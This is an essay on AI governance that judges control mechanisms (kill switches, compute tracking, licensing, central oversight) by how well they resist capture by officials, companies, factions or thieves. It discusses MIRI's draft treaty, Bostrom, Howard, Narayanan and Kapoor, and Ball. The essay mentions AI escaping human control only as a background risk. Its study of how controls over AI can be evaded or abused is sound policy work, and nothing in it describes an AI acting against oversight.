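# Capture resistance as a design criterion for AI control mechanisms

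## What the test asks of a control mechanism

A control mechanism for AI is a technical or legal means for someone outside an AI system to stop, limit, track or inspect it. For the most advanced systems, governments and researchers have proposed four main kinds: remote shutdown, tracking of the computing power (compute) that AI runs on, licensing of developers or of model releases, and central oversight of the models themselves. People who argue for building one usually assume that its holder will use it for its public purpose. Capture happens when someone takes over the mechanism, openly or quietly, and uses it for their own ends. Capture resistance is a criterion for judging designs by how they perform after capture.

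Suppose a law gives one official a switch that can shut down any large AI system in the country. There are good reasons to want one. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, describes a regulator who receives evidence of an imminent emergency and has to stop several companies' systems at once. But suppose this official runs a government AI programme, or has a stake in one developer, and a rival's system is doing better. The official declares an emergency, turns off the rival's system and leaves their own running.

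Two separate harms follow. The first is selective use, in which the official aims the control at the rival and spares others. The rival and its users lose a system that may have been perfectly safe. The second is self-exemption, in which nobody will turn off the official's own system however badly it behaves, so the public loses its protection against that system. Either can occur alone. An official who never touches a competitor can still exempt a favoured system for years, and self-exemption is harder to notice because it consists of inaction.

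The switch in this story works perfectly throughout, so the demand that a control "remain effective when seized" is ambiguous. On one natural reading, it asks only that the switch keep working, which is a bad demand because a more reliable switch gives its captor more power. The public needs a mechanism that continues to protect it after someone seizes control.

Governments already target individual companies with controls. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic cannot check its users' nationality at scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's complaint that no coherent legal framework governs when, or by what standard, the government may do this. An honest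 official worried about two particular models would target them just as narrowly, so outsiders cannot tell from the order alone whether the control has been captured.

Two quantities define capture resistance. Surviving protection is how much of the harm prevented under honest control the mechanism still prevents under a captor's control. The captor's gain is what the captor can do to other people that would have been impossible if nobody had built the mechanism. Resistance rises with surviving protection and falls with the captor's gain. The definition needs both, because a switch that nobody builds gives a captor nothing but also protects nobody. If one design protects more but also gives the captor more, the definition does not determine which is more resistant. Choosing between them requires a judgement about how likely capture is and how bad it would be.

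The protection that remains after capture can even be negative. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines a proposal to seal a security processor in with each AI chip, so that the chip itself enforces rules agreed by many states. One state might secretly find a flaw that frees its own chips, then refuse to sign any change to the rules, while everyone else's chips remain bound by them. The other states would then be worse off than if they had never joined.

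### An old rule for designing governments

People judged institutions by their worst likely holder long before computers existed. Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), reports an established maxim that whoever designs a constitution should suppose every man "a knave". He thinks it odd that a maxim could be true in politics and "false in fact", and explains this by how people behave in groups. Honour restrains a private person, but party members can count on their own side's approval for whatever serves the party. Self-interest also needs to move only a majority to decide what an assembly does. Hume adds that, because holders differ in ambition and ability, the same power may be too great in one person's hands and too little in another's. The official's switch has this problem, since no setting of its strength suits every official who might hold it.

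Alexander Hamilton borrowed the maxim directly from Hume's essay. James Madison, writing in 1788 as Publius, in *The Federalist 51*, put the problem in two steps: enable the government to control the governed, then oblige it to control itself. Elections were the main check, and experience had taught the need for "auxiliary precautions" besides. Madison's worry about giving a president an absolute veto comes close to the two harms above. On ordinary occasions the president might lack the firmness to use it, and on extraordinary ones it "might be perfidiously abused". (The failure to act that Madison had in mind was weakness, where self-exemption is self-dealing, but the public goes unprotected in both.)

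Karl Popper turned the rule into a general question in *The Open Society And Its Enemies* (1945), asking how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He wanted this to replace the question of who should rule, which political thought had asked since Plato. Popper himself thought that rulers had rarely been above average, morally or intellectually, but he said that his argument requires only the weaker premise that governments are not always good or wise. The capture test also requires only this premise, so one can apply the test without believing that today's regulators are corrupt.

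Popper's own answer, restated in *The open society and its enemies revisited* (1988), was a constitution that lets a majority vote dismiss the government. A vote is a slow remedy when someone misuses a switch that works in minutes. Popper also compared institutions to fortresses, which need both good design and a good garrison, so a mechanism that passes the test still needs decent people appointed to run it.

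### The four mechanisms

Remote shutdown acts on systems that are already running. A powerful system runs across many machines, so no single off button exists, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. A government can instead order the developer to act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from July of that year, would require large developers to keep the technical means to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down entirely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use those means after determining that a serious incident had occurred. The broadcaster DW reports that the sponsors want the department to have clear authority to step in when a company loses control of its system. Alternatively, each chip could need a regularly renewed cryptographic permission, called an operating licence, and slow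 down or stop without it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that such off-switches still need research and development.

In compute tracking, cloud companies, chip makers and customs offices give an agency records of who owns advanced chips, where the chips are and who rents time on them. Some of this is already possible using billing records and trade data. Ansari classes three further methods as near-term: identity checks on large customers, a registry that follows each chip from factory to disposal, and a location check that times a signal's round trip between the chip and known servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves that the chip is nearby. Tracking only gives the agency information, but with good records an official can identify exactly whom to stop.

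Under a licensing system, a developer needs an agency's approval before training a model above a certain size, or before releasing one, and the agency can refuse. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and it puts extra duties on the developer, but it doesn't require approval in advance. US export controls are closer to a true licence, since the Commerce Department can decide which foreign buyers may have advanced chips. The June 2026 order against Anthropic drew on the same body of law.

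Under central oversight, one body gets access to frontier models, those at or near the most advanced level of their time, and tests them. Britain's AI Security Institute does this before release, by voluntary agreement with developers. Some researchers want an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The overseer has power because other authorities act on its verdicts and because its access lets its staff see into every competitor's work.

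### Who might take one over

Economists have studied capture by regulated companies more than any other kind. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) warns that if governments gain more control over compute, corporations may try to use state power for their own ends. A company could do this without controlling the mechanism itself, by persuading whoever controls it that the company's rivals are the danger.

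A ruling government is an unusual captor because it may already control the mechanism lawfully. Capture then means changing the purpose for which the mechanism is used. Sastry and colleagues list the suppression of dissent among the historical harms of centralised power, and Ansari names abuse by authoritarian governments as a risk of central control over compute. Scholars disagree about whether companies or governments are the more likely captors, and the test covers both.

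The captor may also be a faction inside the overseeing body, such as a director with a few deputies or a bare majority of a board. Hume's remark about assemblies applies here, since the faction does not have to win over everyone. The body looks unchanged to the public.

The last threat is an outsider who steals the keys or breaks into the system. Sastry and colleagues note that kill switches create security risks, and that tracking concentrates information in ways that attract bad actors. Ansari doubts that even a state could tamper with thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacturing, which would spread through a whole production run.

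A safeguard that stops one captor can be useless against another. For example, strong cryptography keeps out a burglar but not a minister with a valid key, and a court that can restrain a faction does little to stop a burglar.

### The five questions

The same five questions apply to every mechanism, whoever holds it:

1. How many independent parties must agree to its use?
2. Can the holder aim it at a chosen target?
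3. Can outsiders see its use?
4. Does its use expire, and can someone undo it?
5. What protection remains if the holder refuses to apply it?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) is a precedent for this method. It applies six fixed questions from political theory to six governance arrangements, from sentencing software in US courts to the voluntary promises of AI companies. Two of its standards resemble the two quantities used here. "Non-domination" requires that nobody hold an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives, which is close to limiting the captor's gain. "Institutional resilience" requires that an arrangement have no single point of failure and weaken gradually under stress, which is close to surviving protection. Rost found that non-domination was under strain more consistently than resilience was. Because one analyst rated only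 six cases, this finding is a hypothesis, and Rost presents it as one.

The number of signatures a mechanism requires can be a misleading measure of consent. Suppose chips run only with a current licence, which must be signed by at least k out of n governments. Disabling a chip then requires n − k + 1 governments to withhold their signatures. With five governments, any one of them can disable the chip alone if k = 5, but all five must refuse if k = 1. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests the k = 1 arrangement as a guard against abuse. This gives a captor less to gain, but it also weakens protection, because one government friendly to a dangerous user can keep that user's chips running. The number of signatures is also misleading when the keyholders are not independent, since five who answer to one president effectively count as one.

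Whether a control can be aimed at particular users depends largely on how much discretion it leaves. The same paper contrasts rulesets, which bind every user of the chips equally and predictably, with discretionary mechanisms, which let some authority restrict particular users' devices more or less at will. Some designs fall in between. A region lock makes a chip stop working when it is too far from an approved server, so the servers' owner can choose which places to restrict but not which devices within them. A guaranteed baseline, under which small clusters of chips may always run anything, limits how much any target can lose.

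Selective use is easier to make visible than self-exemption. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require a report to Congress on every emergency order, but it would exempt the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information law. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further by proposing formal seats for civil society groups, with access to audit logs and standing to challenge decisions. But an official who spares a friend's system issues no order, so there is nothing to report. Outsiders could catch this only if they had a record of the incidents on which the control's holder declined to act.

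An emergency order that lapses after a week limits a captor's power, but an operating licence that lapses after a week adds to it, because the chip stops by default and the captor can shut it down by not renewing the licence. The House bill sets no end date for an order. A company may petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime, and the petition fails if the Secretary has not ruled after five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. The bill makes a shutdown technically reversible by requiring the company to preserve the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Some chip designs would respond to tampering by blowing microscopic fuses, which is irreversible.

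The fifth question is the easiest to overlook in a proposal, because it concerns a control that nobody is using. Under the House bill, the Secretary "may" order a shutdown, but the bill gives nobody the means to compel one. If the Secretary refused, some protection would remain. According to Axios, OpenAI tells its responders to pause suspicious AI activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. That pause does not require a government order, but it does depend on the company, which may itself be the captor. Chips that enforce a fixed ruleset would keep enforcing it without anyone's decision, at least until someone with enough signatures changed the rules.

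Self-exemption may not even require a refusal. The House bill covers only organisations that offer their AI to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it does not cover a government agency that runs a powerful model purely for its own use. The Secretary, who can order the shutdowns, must also revise those definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, and so would help decide who is exempt.

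## The view that strong central controls are needed and law can hold them

Many people who take capture seriously still want strong central controls. They think that advanced AI without such controls is more dangerous than controls held by the wrong people, and that ordinary law can restrain whoever holds them. The best-known argument for the first claim comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in 2019 what a civilisation would have to do to survive its own inventions. His argument is mostly about technologies other than AI.

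### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, and Bostrom attributes this to luck.

Nuclear weapons are the main example. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world with different physics, where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. A government could ban the research and confiscate batteries, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method and people would hide some of their batteries. Sooner or later, people would start destroying cities.

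The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's people die, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. The default condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns. Second, the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely, and a few people (the "apocalyptic residual") are willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

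Changing people's motives would not help much. Suppose nobody knows how many willing attackers a new technology would need to cause devastation, and the number could lie anywhere across six orders of magnitude, each equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers averts disaster only if the number needed lies between half the old total and all of it. That range spans log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, orders of magnitude, which is 5% of the six. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of willing attackers would cut this kind of risk by 5% or 10%.

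The other two features are preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing would mean watching citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. In Bostrom's extreme version, everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. If this cost about $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1% of world output. Global governance is for cases where states themselves have reason to do the damage. In a footnote, Bostrom gives the example of a race to build superintelligent machines, in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

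Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball appears, because a surveillance system takes years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. One could build the capacity early and leave it mostly unused. The same argument is the basic case for an AI off switch.

Bostrom acknowledges that a system on standby is "turnkey totalitarianism", which carries a risk even if its builders never intend to activate it. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. As a safeguard, Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates, and showing each only the information it needs. Bostrom also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a worse project begun in a crisis, and that even a net increase in that risk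 might be worth accepting.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance. Bostrom's argument also does not require the control to be lawful. He says that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one dominant superpower imposing its will in an emergency would be enough. The claim that law can hold strong controls therefore needs separate support.

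### The off switch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has worked out the most detailed plan of this kind for AI. In 2024 MIRI asked governments and AI labs to install an "off-switch", which Barnett and Scher (2025) define in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to halt dangerous AI development on demand. They want the world to use it eventually, for a moratorium that might last decades, but they think even people who oppose a halt should want the ability to call one.

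*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) turns the plan into a draft treaty. The United States and China would jointly control the switch as the first and perhaps only members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work under a Director-General, whom the Council would appoint for four years and could recall. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

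The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a monitored facility. The Council might be able to disable chips remotely if it could not verify their use. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would let people train dangerous systems on fewer chips. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and track where they work to enforce these restrictions. People could keep running existing models.

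Several provisions deal with abuse. The Director-General can tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. A state may use sabotage or even military force against a project to build superintelligence, but normally only as a last resort. It must publish its reasons and stop when the threat ends, and it may not use the action as a pretext for regime change or taking territory. Any member can complain that another has misused this power, and the accused state has five days to explain itself. If that doesn't settle the dispute, the Council can judge it.

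These rules would restrain a rogue Director-General quite well, but they are weaker against the two Council members. The Council needs consensus for any active decision, so the United States or China could apparently block a ruling against itself. The draft also gives inspectors less physical access to facilities that are sensitive for national security, where a government would be most likely to exempt itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that unequal inspections might look unfair, but they expect intelligence agencies and militaries to resist anything stricter.

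A government that turned the system on its own citizens would face even fewer obstacles. Under the draft treaty, each state must create or empower an agency to police restricted research and punish violators, but the state largely decides how that agency is designed. Whistleblowers could get asylum for reporting treaty breaches or extinction risks, but an official who reported that the government was using chip records against its opponents might not qualify. Scher and colleagues say that narrow authority, transparency and multilateral control would reduce such abuse, so the plan depends on domestic law to limit what a government does to its own citizens.

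Bostrom's point about calm times also applies here. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft describes a gradual path to adoption, but it also lists an alarming crisis or near miss among the events that might create the political will. Legislators writing emergency powers in the week after a disaster would have little time for safeguards.

### Whether the world could recover from a bad government

Three arguments support accepting the remaining danger. One compares what each kind of disaster would leave behind:

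1. An AI system that escapes human control could kill everyone, and nobody could undo that.
2. A bad government may fall, and people could then repair some of the damage.
3. If the two dangers are about equally likely, people should prefer to risk the one they could recover from.
4. So governments should build strong controls, even though a bad government may one day hold them.

Scher and colleagues hold something close to this. They list police-state oppression and extreme concentrations of power among the risks that "humanity can probably survive", and they call AI systems that permanently disempower humanity a greater and more irreversible risk. (How likely each danger is matters a great deal, but it is a separate question.)

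The claim that people could recover from a bad government is in doubt if AI can stop that government from falling. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and clerks, and regimes have collapsed when enough of them refused orders. A ruler whose AI systems did that work would have less to fear from refusals. Bostrom's stricter version of the hypothesis counts a permanent blighting of humanity's future as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction. Scher and colleagues themselves warn of "permanent authoritarian lock-in".

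They reply that permanent tyranny requires superintelligence, and a halt would prevent anyone from having it. They say that on the present course a private company will probably build it, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. They conclude that doing nothing carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule than their treaty does.

This reply is good as long as the halt also binds the people who run it. If someone captures the switch, stops everyone else's training and secretly continues their own, the switch removes their competition and helps produce the ruler that the argument was meant to prevent. The draft's best feature is that two rivals run the halt and inspect each other. This makes such abuse harder, and a purely national switch has no such check.

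Barnett and Scher, who wrote the plan, were also less confident than this when they rated four possible futures. They gave the off switch a "Mid" risk of harmful lock-in, the same rating as a lightly regulated world like today's. Only a race led by the US government got "High". The two "Mid" risks could still differ, since the scale has only three levels, and the present course might turn into a government race. Even so, the ratings are weak support for "far greater".

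Existing models are a further difficulty. The draft mainly restricts training, so a government could keep using any AI that existed when the halt began, including for surveillance. A later halt would leave a bad government with more capable AI. Scher and colleagues say that controls on running models would have to be more invasive.

### How much a switch adds to the power of a state

The next argument concerns the captor's gain:

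1. Whoever captures a national shutdown mechanism will usually be a government, or will control one.
2. A government already commands police, courts and power grids, and can use them to close a data centre or arrest a company's staff.
3. So the mechanism gives its captor little new power.
4. Since it also protects the public from dangerous AI, governments should build it.

There is evidence for this view. Scher and colleagues point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Aaron Scher's *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* describes the treaty's measures as things governments have done before "to some extent". The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 is more direct evidence, because existing export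 law was enough and nobody had to build a kill switch first.

But a ready-made mechanism is faster and more precise than a police raid. Cutting the power to a data centre stops every customer in the building. According to Axios, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, a commercial product, lets an operator stop a single request, a single session, one AI agent or a company's whole account. A government with that kind of access could shut off one newspaper's AI tools without affecting other customers. It could also do so without the witnesses a raid would have, since users whose credentials stop working may blame a technical fault. A raid also needs many people to obey orders, and any of them might refuse or talk to a journalist.

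The argument is also hard to reconcile with the case for building the mechanism, since there would be little reason to build it if existing powers were nearly as good. Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to find and register every large cluster, with help from intelligence agencies, because no government can account for them all today.

Proponents of strong central controls reply that the same mechanism can add a great deal to the public's safety and much less to a tyrant's power. An honest controller has to find every dangerous cluster, including hidden ones, because missing one could be fatal. A tyrant who wants to cripple a rival doesn't need that search, since the addresses of the big AI companies are public.

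This argument holds for shutting down a large domestic company. It holds less well for small targets, such as a university lab with a $500,000 cluster, which a national registry would make easy to find. It holds badly for chips abroad, which a government could shut down by remote command but could not send police to seize. The treaty's lists of researchers and their employers would also be new, and useful to a government that wanted to pressure them. The argument does not cover an outsider who stole the shutdown keys. The thief would not control a police force or power grid, so nearly all of their new power would come from the mechanism.

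### Whether emergency powers end when they should

The last argument is where the law comes in:

1. Courts, legislatures and expiry dates have restrained other emergency powers.
2. Legislators can put a shutdown power under the same restraints.
3. So the law can hold a shutdown power too.

Legal restraints sometimes work, and they can work quickly. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful in June, and the government returned the mills.

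Other powers have lasted far longer than the events that prompted them. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency declared by a US president ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis. The hostages came home in January 1981, but later presidents kept renewing the emergency for more than four decades. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution. In 2019, both houses voted to end the emergency at the Mexican border, and President Trump vetoed the resolution.

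Some of the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for their own treaty support the same conclusion. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain nuclear information secret by default, no matter who discovers it, and the rule is still in force. A magazine's plan in 1979 to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb led to a case that might have let the Supreme Court decide whether the rule violates free speech, but the government dropped the case as moot. The US government also treated cryptography as a military export until 1996, which held back private companies' development of it. These examples show that a security power can survive for generations without a court settling whether it is constitutional. They don't show how long a typical emergency power lasts, because these laws were permanent from the start and Scher and colleagues chose them for their similarity to AI controls.

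A defender can reply that emergency powers may last a long time without being abused. The Iran emergency has mainly served as a legal basis for sanctions, which both parties have supported. The danger from nuclear secrets did not end with the war, and the danger from AI could also persist. This is a fair reply, but accepting it gives up much of the protection that expiry dates were supposed to provide. If a halt needs to last for decades, many successive governments will control it, and even a 1% chance of capture each year would add up to about 26% over thirty years.

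An expiry date on emergency powers is more effective when the official who wants the power cannot extend it. An American president can renew an emergency alone, so the yearly deadline does little to limit the power. Under the draft treaty, the Director-General's emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agree to keep them. The House's AI Kill Switch Act is weak by this standard because its shutdown orders have no end date.

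The treaty as a whole would not expire either. Its members would hold a review conference every three years, but only the Council could amend the text. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, disable its large chip clusters or place them under Council-approved control. This requirement is sound, because a state that left with its chips could start racing towards superintelligence the next day. But it also means that a legislature that caught its own government abusing the controls could not simply repeal them. The country could leave the treaty lawfully only by giving up most of its capacity to run advanced AI.

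## The view that a control a tyrant could use should not be built

If a country cannot easily repeal a control after its own government has abused it, the safest time to refuse the control is before anyone builds it. The security expert Bruce Schneier made this argument about encryption long before it came up for AI. In 2000 he warned, with a national registry of encryption keys in mind, that it is "poor civic hygiene to install technologies that could someday facilitate a police state" (quoted in Huffman, 2015, *Quote of the day*). Just as people wash their hands before anyone is ill, someone who trusts the present government can still oppose the registry.

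In *Technology Shouldn't Give Big Brother a Head Start* (2009), Schneier argued that surveillance systems also attract users their builders did not intend. Analysts at the US National Security Agency had used the agency's systems to spy on wives and girlfriends, and in Greece someone still unidentified had switched on a dormant wiretapping feature in the phone network to listen to the prime minister. In *Wiretapping the Internet* (2010), Schneier compared such systems to a rule limiting every car to 50 miles an hour so that the police can catch getaway drivers. Because honest drivers far outnumber bank robbers, the rule would do society much more harm than good.

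Taken literally, Schneier's warning would rule out too much. Tax records and identity cards could also help a police state, and few people would give them up. The comparison with getaway cars is a better guide because it considers both harms and benefits, but it holds only if the damage one criminal can do is limited. If one user in ten million could start a pandemic with an AI system's help, the honesty of the rest would not be enough reason to reject strong controls. Opponents of such controls need to show that the controls make the worst outcomes more likely, or that something else would prevent them.

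The economist Bryan Caplan argued the first of these in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. In Caplan's account, foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, while the Soviet Union and China relaxed their control after Stalin and Mao died and less committed successors took over, whose faith weakened as they saw richer, freer countries. A totalitarian world government would face no foreign armies and no such comparison. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that one would arise in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. His estimate fell to 0.1% if the number of independent countries never dropped, and rose to 25% if it dropped to one.

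Caplan admitted that these numbers are guesses, but the reasoning applies directly to Bostrom's case for global governance. People might set up a world government to prevent some other disaster and thereby remove what has ended past tyrannies. MIRI's draft treaty is less exposed to this objection because the United States and China would remain separate, rival states.

### How licences could concentrate power

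Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, made the best-known argument of this kind about AI itself. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) responded to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most advanced models, and possibly licences to develop them. Many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

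Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can make a computer that is incapable of sending a blackmail threat. A regulator who insists on a guarantee can only deny the public access to the model itself and let them use a narrow service, such as ChatGPT. The company's staff still have the whole model and can retrain it, study its weights and use it to build the next one, so their lead over everyone else grows.

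Howard then argues that licensing would do the most damage in the case it was meant for, that of very powerful AI. If AI levels off as a useful but ordinary technology, licensing does some harm by protecting a few companies from competition, but society can live with that. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing hands it to a small group, and the board that grants the licences might become the most powerful body in the world. Ambitious people would try to join the licensed companies or the board, or to steal the weights, which anyone who has them can copy. Howard thinks enforcement would also have to reach ordinary homes, because people can pool personal computers over the internet to train a model.

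The claim that thieves can easily copy models is in tension with the claim that power will stay concentrated, because theft should soon spread that power. Howard answers that stolen models go to governments, criminals and people with connections, while the law-abiding public gets only the narrow service. That is plausible for models that leak quietly, but less so for a model whose weights end up on a public website.

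Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, are less worried than Howard about a sudden struggle for power and more worried about brittle defences. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download). Such policies leave many products dependent on a few models, so one flaw can expose all of them at once, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If the weights leak anyway, a society that relied on keeping them secret has no other defence.

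Kapoor and Narayanan extended the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). Nuclear nonproliferation has been very costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent, they say, because the core techniques are widely known and open-weight models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to enforce limits on AI would have to restrict open models, then public access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop.

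American controls have already escalated in this way to some extent. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, describes the growth of US chip export controls in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In October 2022 they covered a narrow range of products for China. Within about two years, smuggling and workarounds had led officials to write rules for large data centres and advanced models all over the world. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic came a month after Kapoor and Narayanan's warning, though the department lifted it after 18 days, as AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* recounts. Controls do tend to escalate, but a government can reverse the escalation. Courts and officials eventually rolled back most of the American restrictions on encryption.

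### What they would do instead

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from an attack or accident, whatever its source. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write an email that tricks a company's employees into giving up their passwords. Whether the email is marketing or fraud depends on how the criminal uses it, and the model has no information about that. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work whoever wrote the message. For biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. They would also pay experts to find flaws in the software of hospitals, schools and power grids, most of which lack good defences today.

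Defences like these do very well on the capture test. A hospital with secure software gives a tyrant nothing to seize, and it stays protected if a bad government comes to power. Records of who buys DNA or laboratory equipment could help a tyrant who seized them, but only against a small part of the population.

Hardening works better if defenders have good tools, so these authors also want to spread AI's capabilities. Software testers have long had programs that find flaws far faster than an unaided person can. Anyone, including criminals, could download these programs, but they became mainly defensive tools because defenders had more money and better access to their own systems. Howard hopes for the same from open models. He would rather have the world's security and biology experts work with powerful AI than leave it to a handful of people at a company.

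For misuse that still happens, Howard relies on liability. He thinks the person who does harm with a general-purpose tool should be liable, and normally not the toolmaker. He would also regulate high-risk uses, and require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it and sometimes to pass an audit first. Narayanan and Kapoor have more doubts about liability, because it is often hard to prove what caused a harm and the fear of lawsuits can discourage useful work. They favour having regulators license particular uses. They believe Cruise, a self-driving car company, fell behind its rival Waymo largely because regulators revoked its licence.

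The objection is to a single authority over AI as a whole, although a captor could abuse driving licences too. A captured transport regulator can ruin a car company, but it cannot stop a newspaper from using a language model.

### Ball's private regulators

Ball agrees that a single government regulator would be dangerous, but he thinks policing the uses of AI is not enough. If AI agents commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the police have 10,000 cases, but the developer may have no duty to prevent more. He also thinks lawsuits against developers are a poor way to create that duty, because juries with no expertise would set the first safety standards and victims would sue the richest company involved instead of the most culpable one. Ball compares a developer to someone who finds a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and who could not afford to sell the water if liable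 for everything the drinkers ever did.

Ball's alternative is a market in private regulators. A legislature would set up a commission of the heads of expert agencies, such as the national standards institute, and appointees of Congress and the president. The commission would license several private bodies with technical skill and independence from the industry. Each body would write its own safety and security standards, certify the developers that met them and audit those developers every year. Developers could choose a certifier or stay out. Ball took much of the idea from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, and he notes that Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the scheme would cover.

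A certified developer could not be sued under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury, over a customer's misuse of its model. The protection would lapse if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would not cover breaches of other laws, or harm from the developer's own use of a model.

Competing certifiers have a reason to be lenient with the companies that pick them. Ball's remedy is collective punishment. Suppose companies A and B both choose the laxest certifier, and B's model then causes a disaster that a careful audit would have prevented. The commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and A loses its protection along with B. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax.

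The threat of losing its licence would be weakest against a lax certifier that had signed up most of the industry, which is where the threat would be most needed. Revoking that licence would expose nearly every major developer to lawsuits at once, so the commission might not dare to do it. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, its clients had to find new auditors and only four large firms were left, which gave regulators a strong reason to keep them all in business. A limit on each certifier's market share would help, but Ball doesn't propose one.

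The scheme resists capture by governments well, but capture by companies less well. A hostile commission could strip a developer of its certifier, but the developer would only return to ordinary liability and could keep its models running. If companies captured a certifier, however, they would get legal immunity in return for very little. People injured through ordinary carelessness would lose their right to sue, so the public could be worse off than with no scheme at all. To limit this, Ball suggests that the immunity could end, or weaken to a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, once damage passed a threshold such as $500 million.

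### Whether companies would fill the gap

If no public authority controls advanced AI, the companies that build it do. Howard's own account supports this, since he lists several forces that favour large companies even without licences: they have the most data, their products bring in more money, they run their own data centres, and they use their best models to build better ones. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argues that the greatest risks of a technology have come from the people who control it, which applies to chief executives as well as ministers.

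Howard replies that the proposed rules would make this worse. In a follow-up essay, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), he distinguishes releasing a model, which means giving out its weights, from deploying it through a company's own service. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly deploy, so a law against risky releases would barely affect them but would stop their open competitors. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) applies the same reasoning to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. The piece argues that restricting access to such models concentrates power in a few companies and draws money away from hardening.

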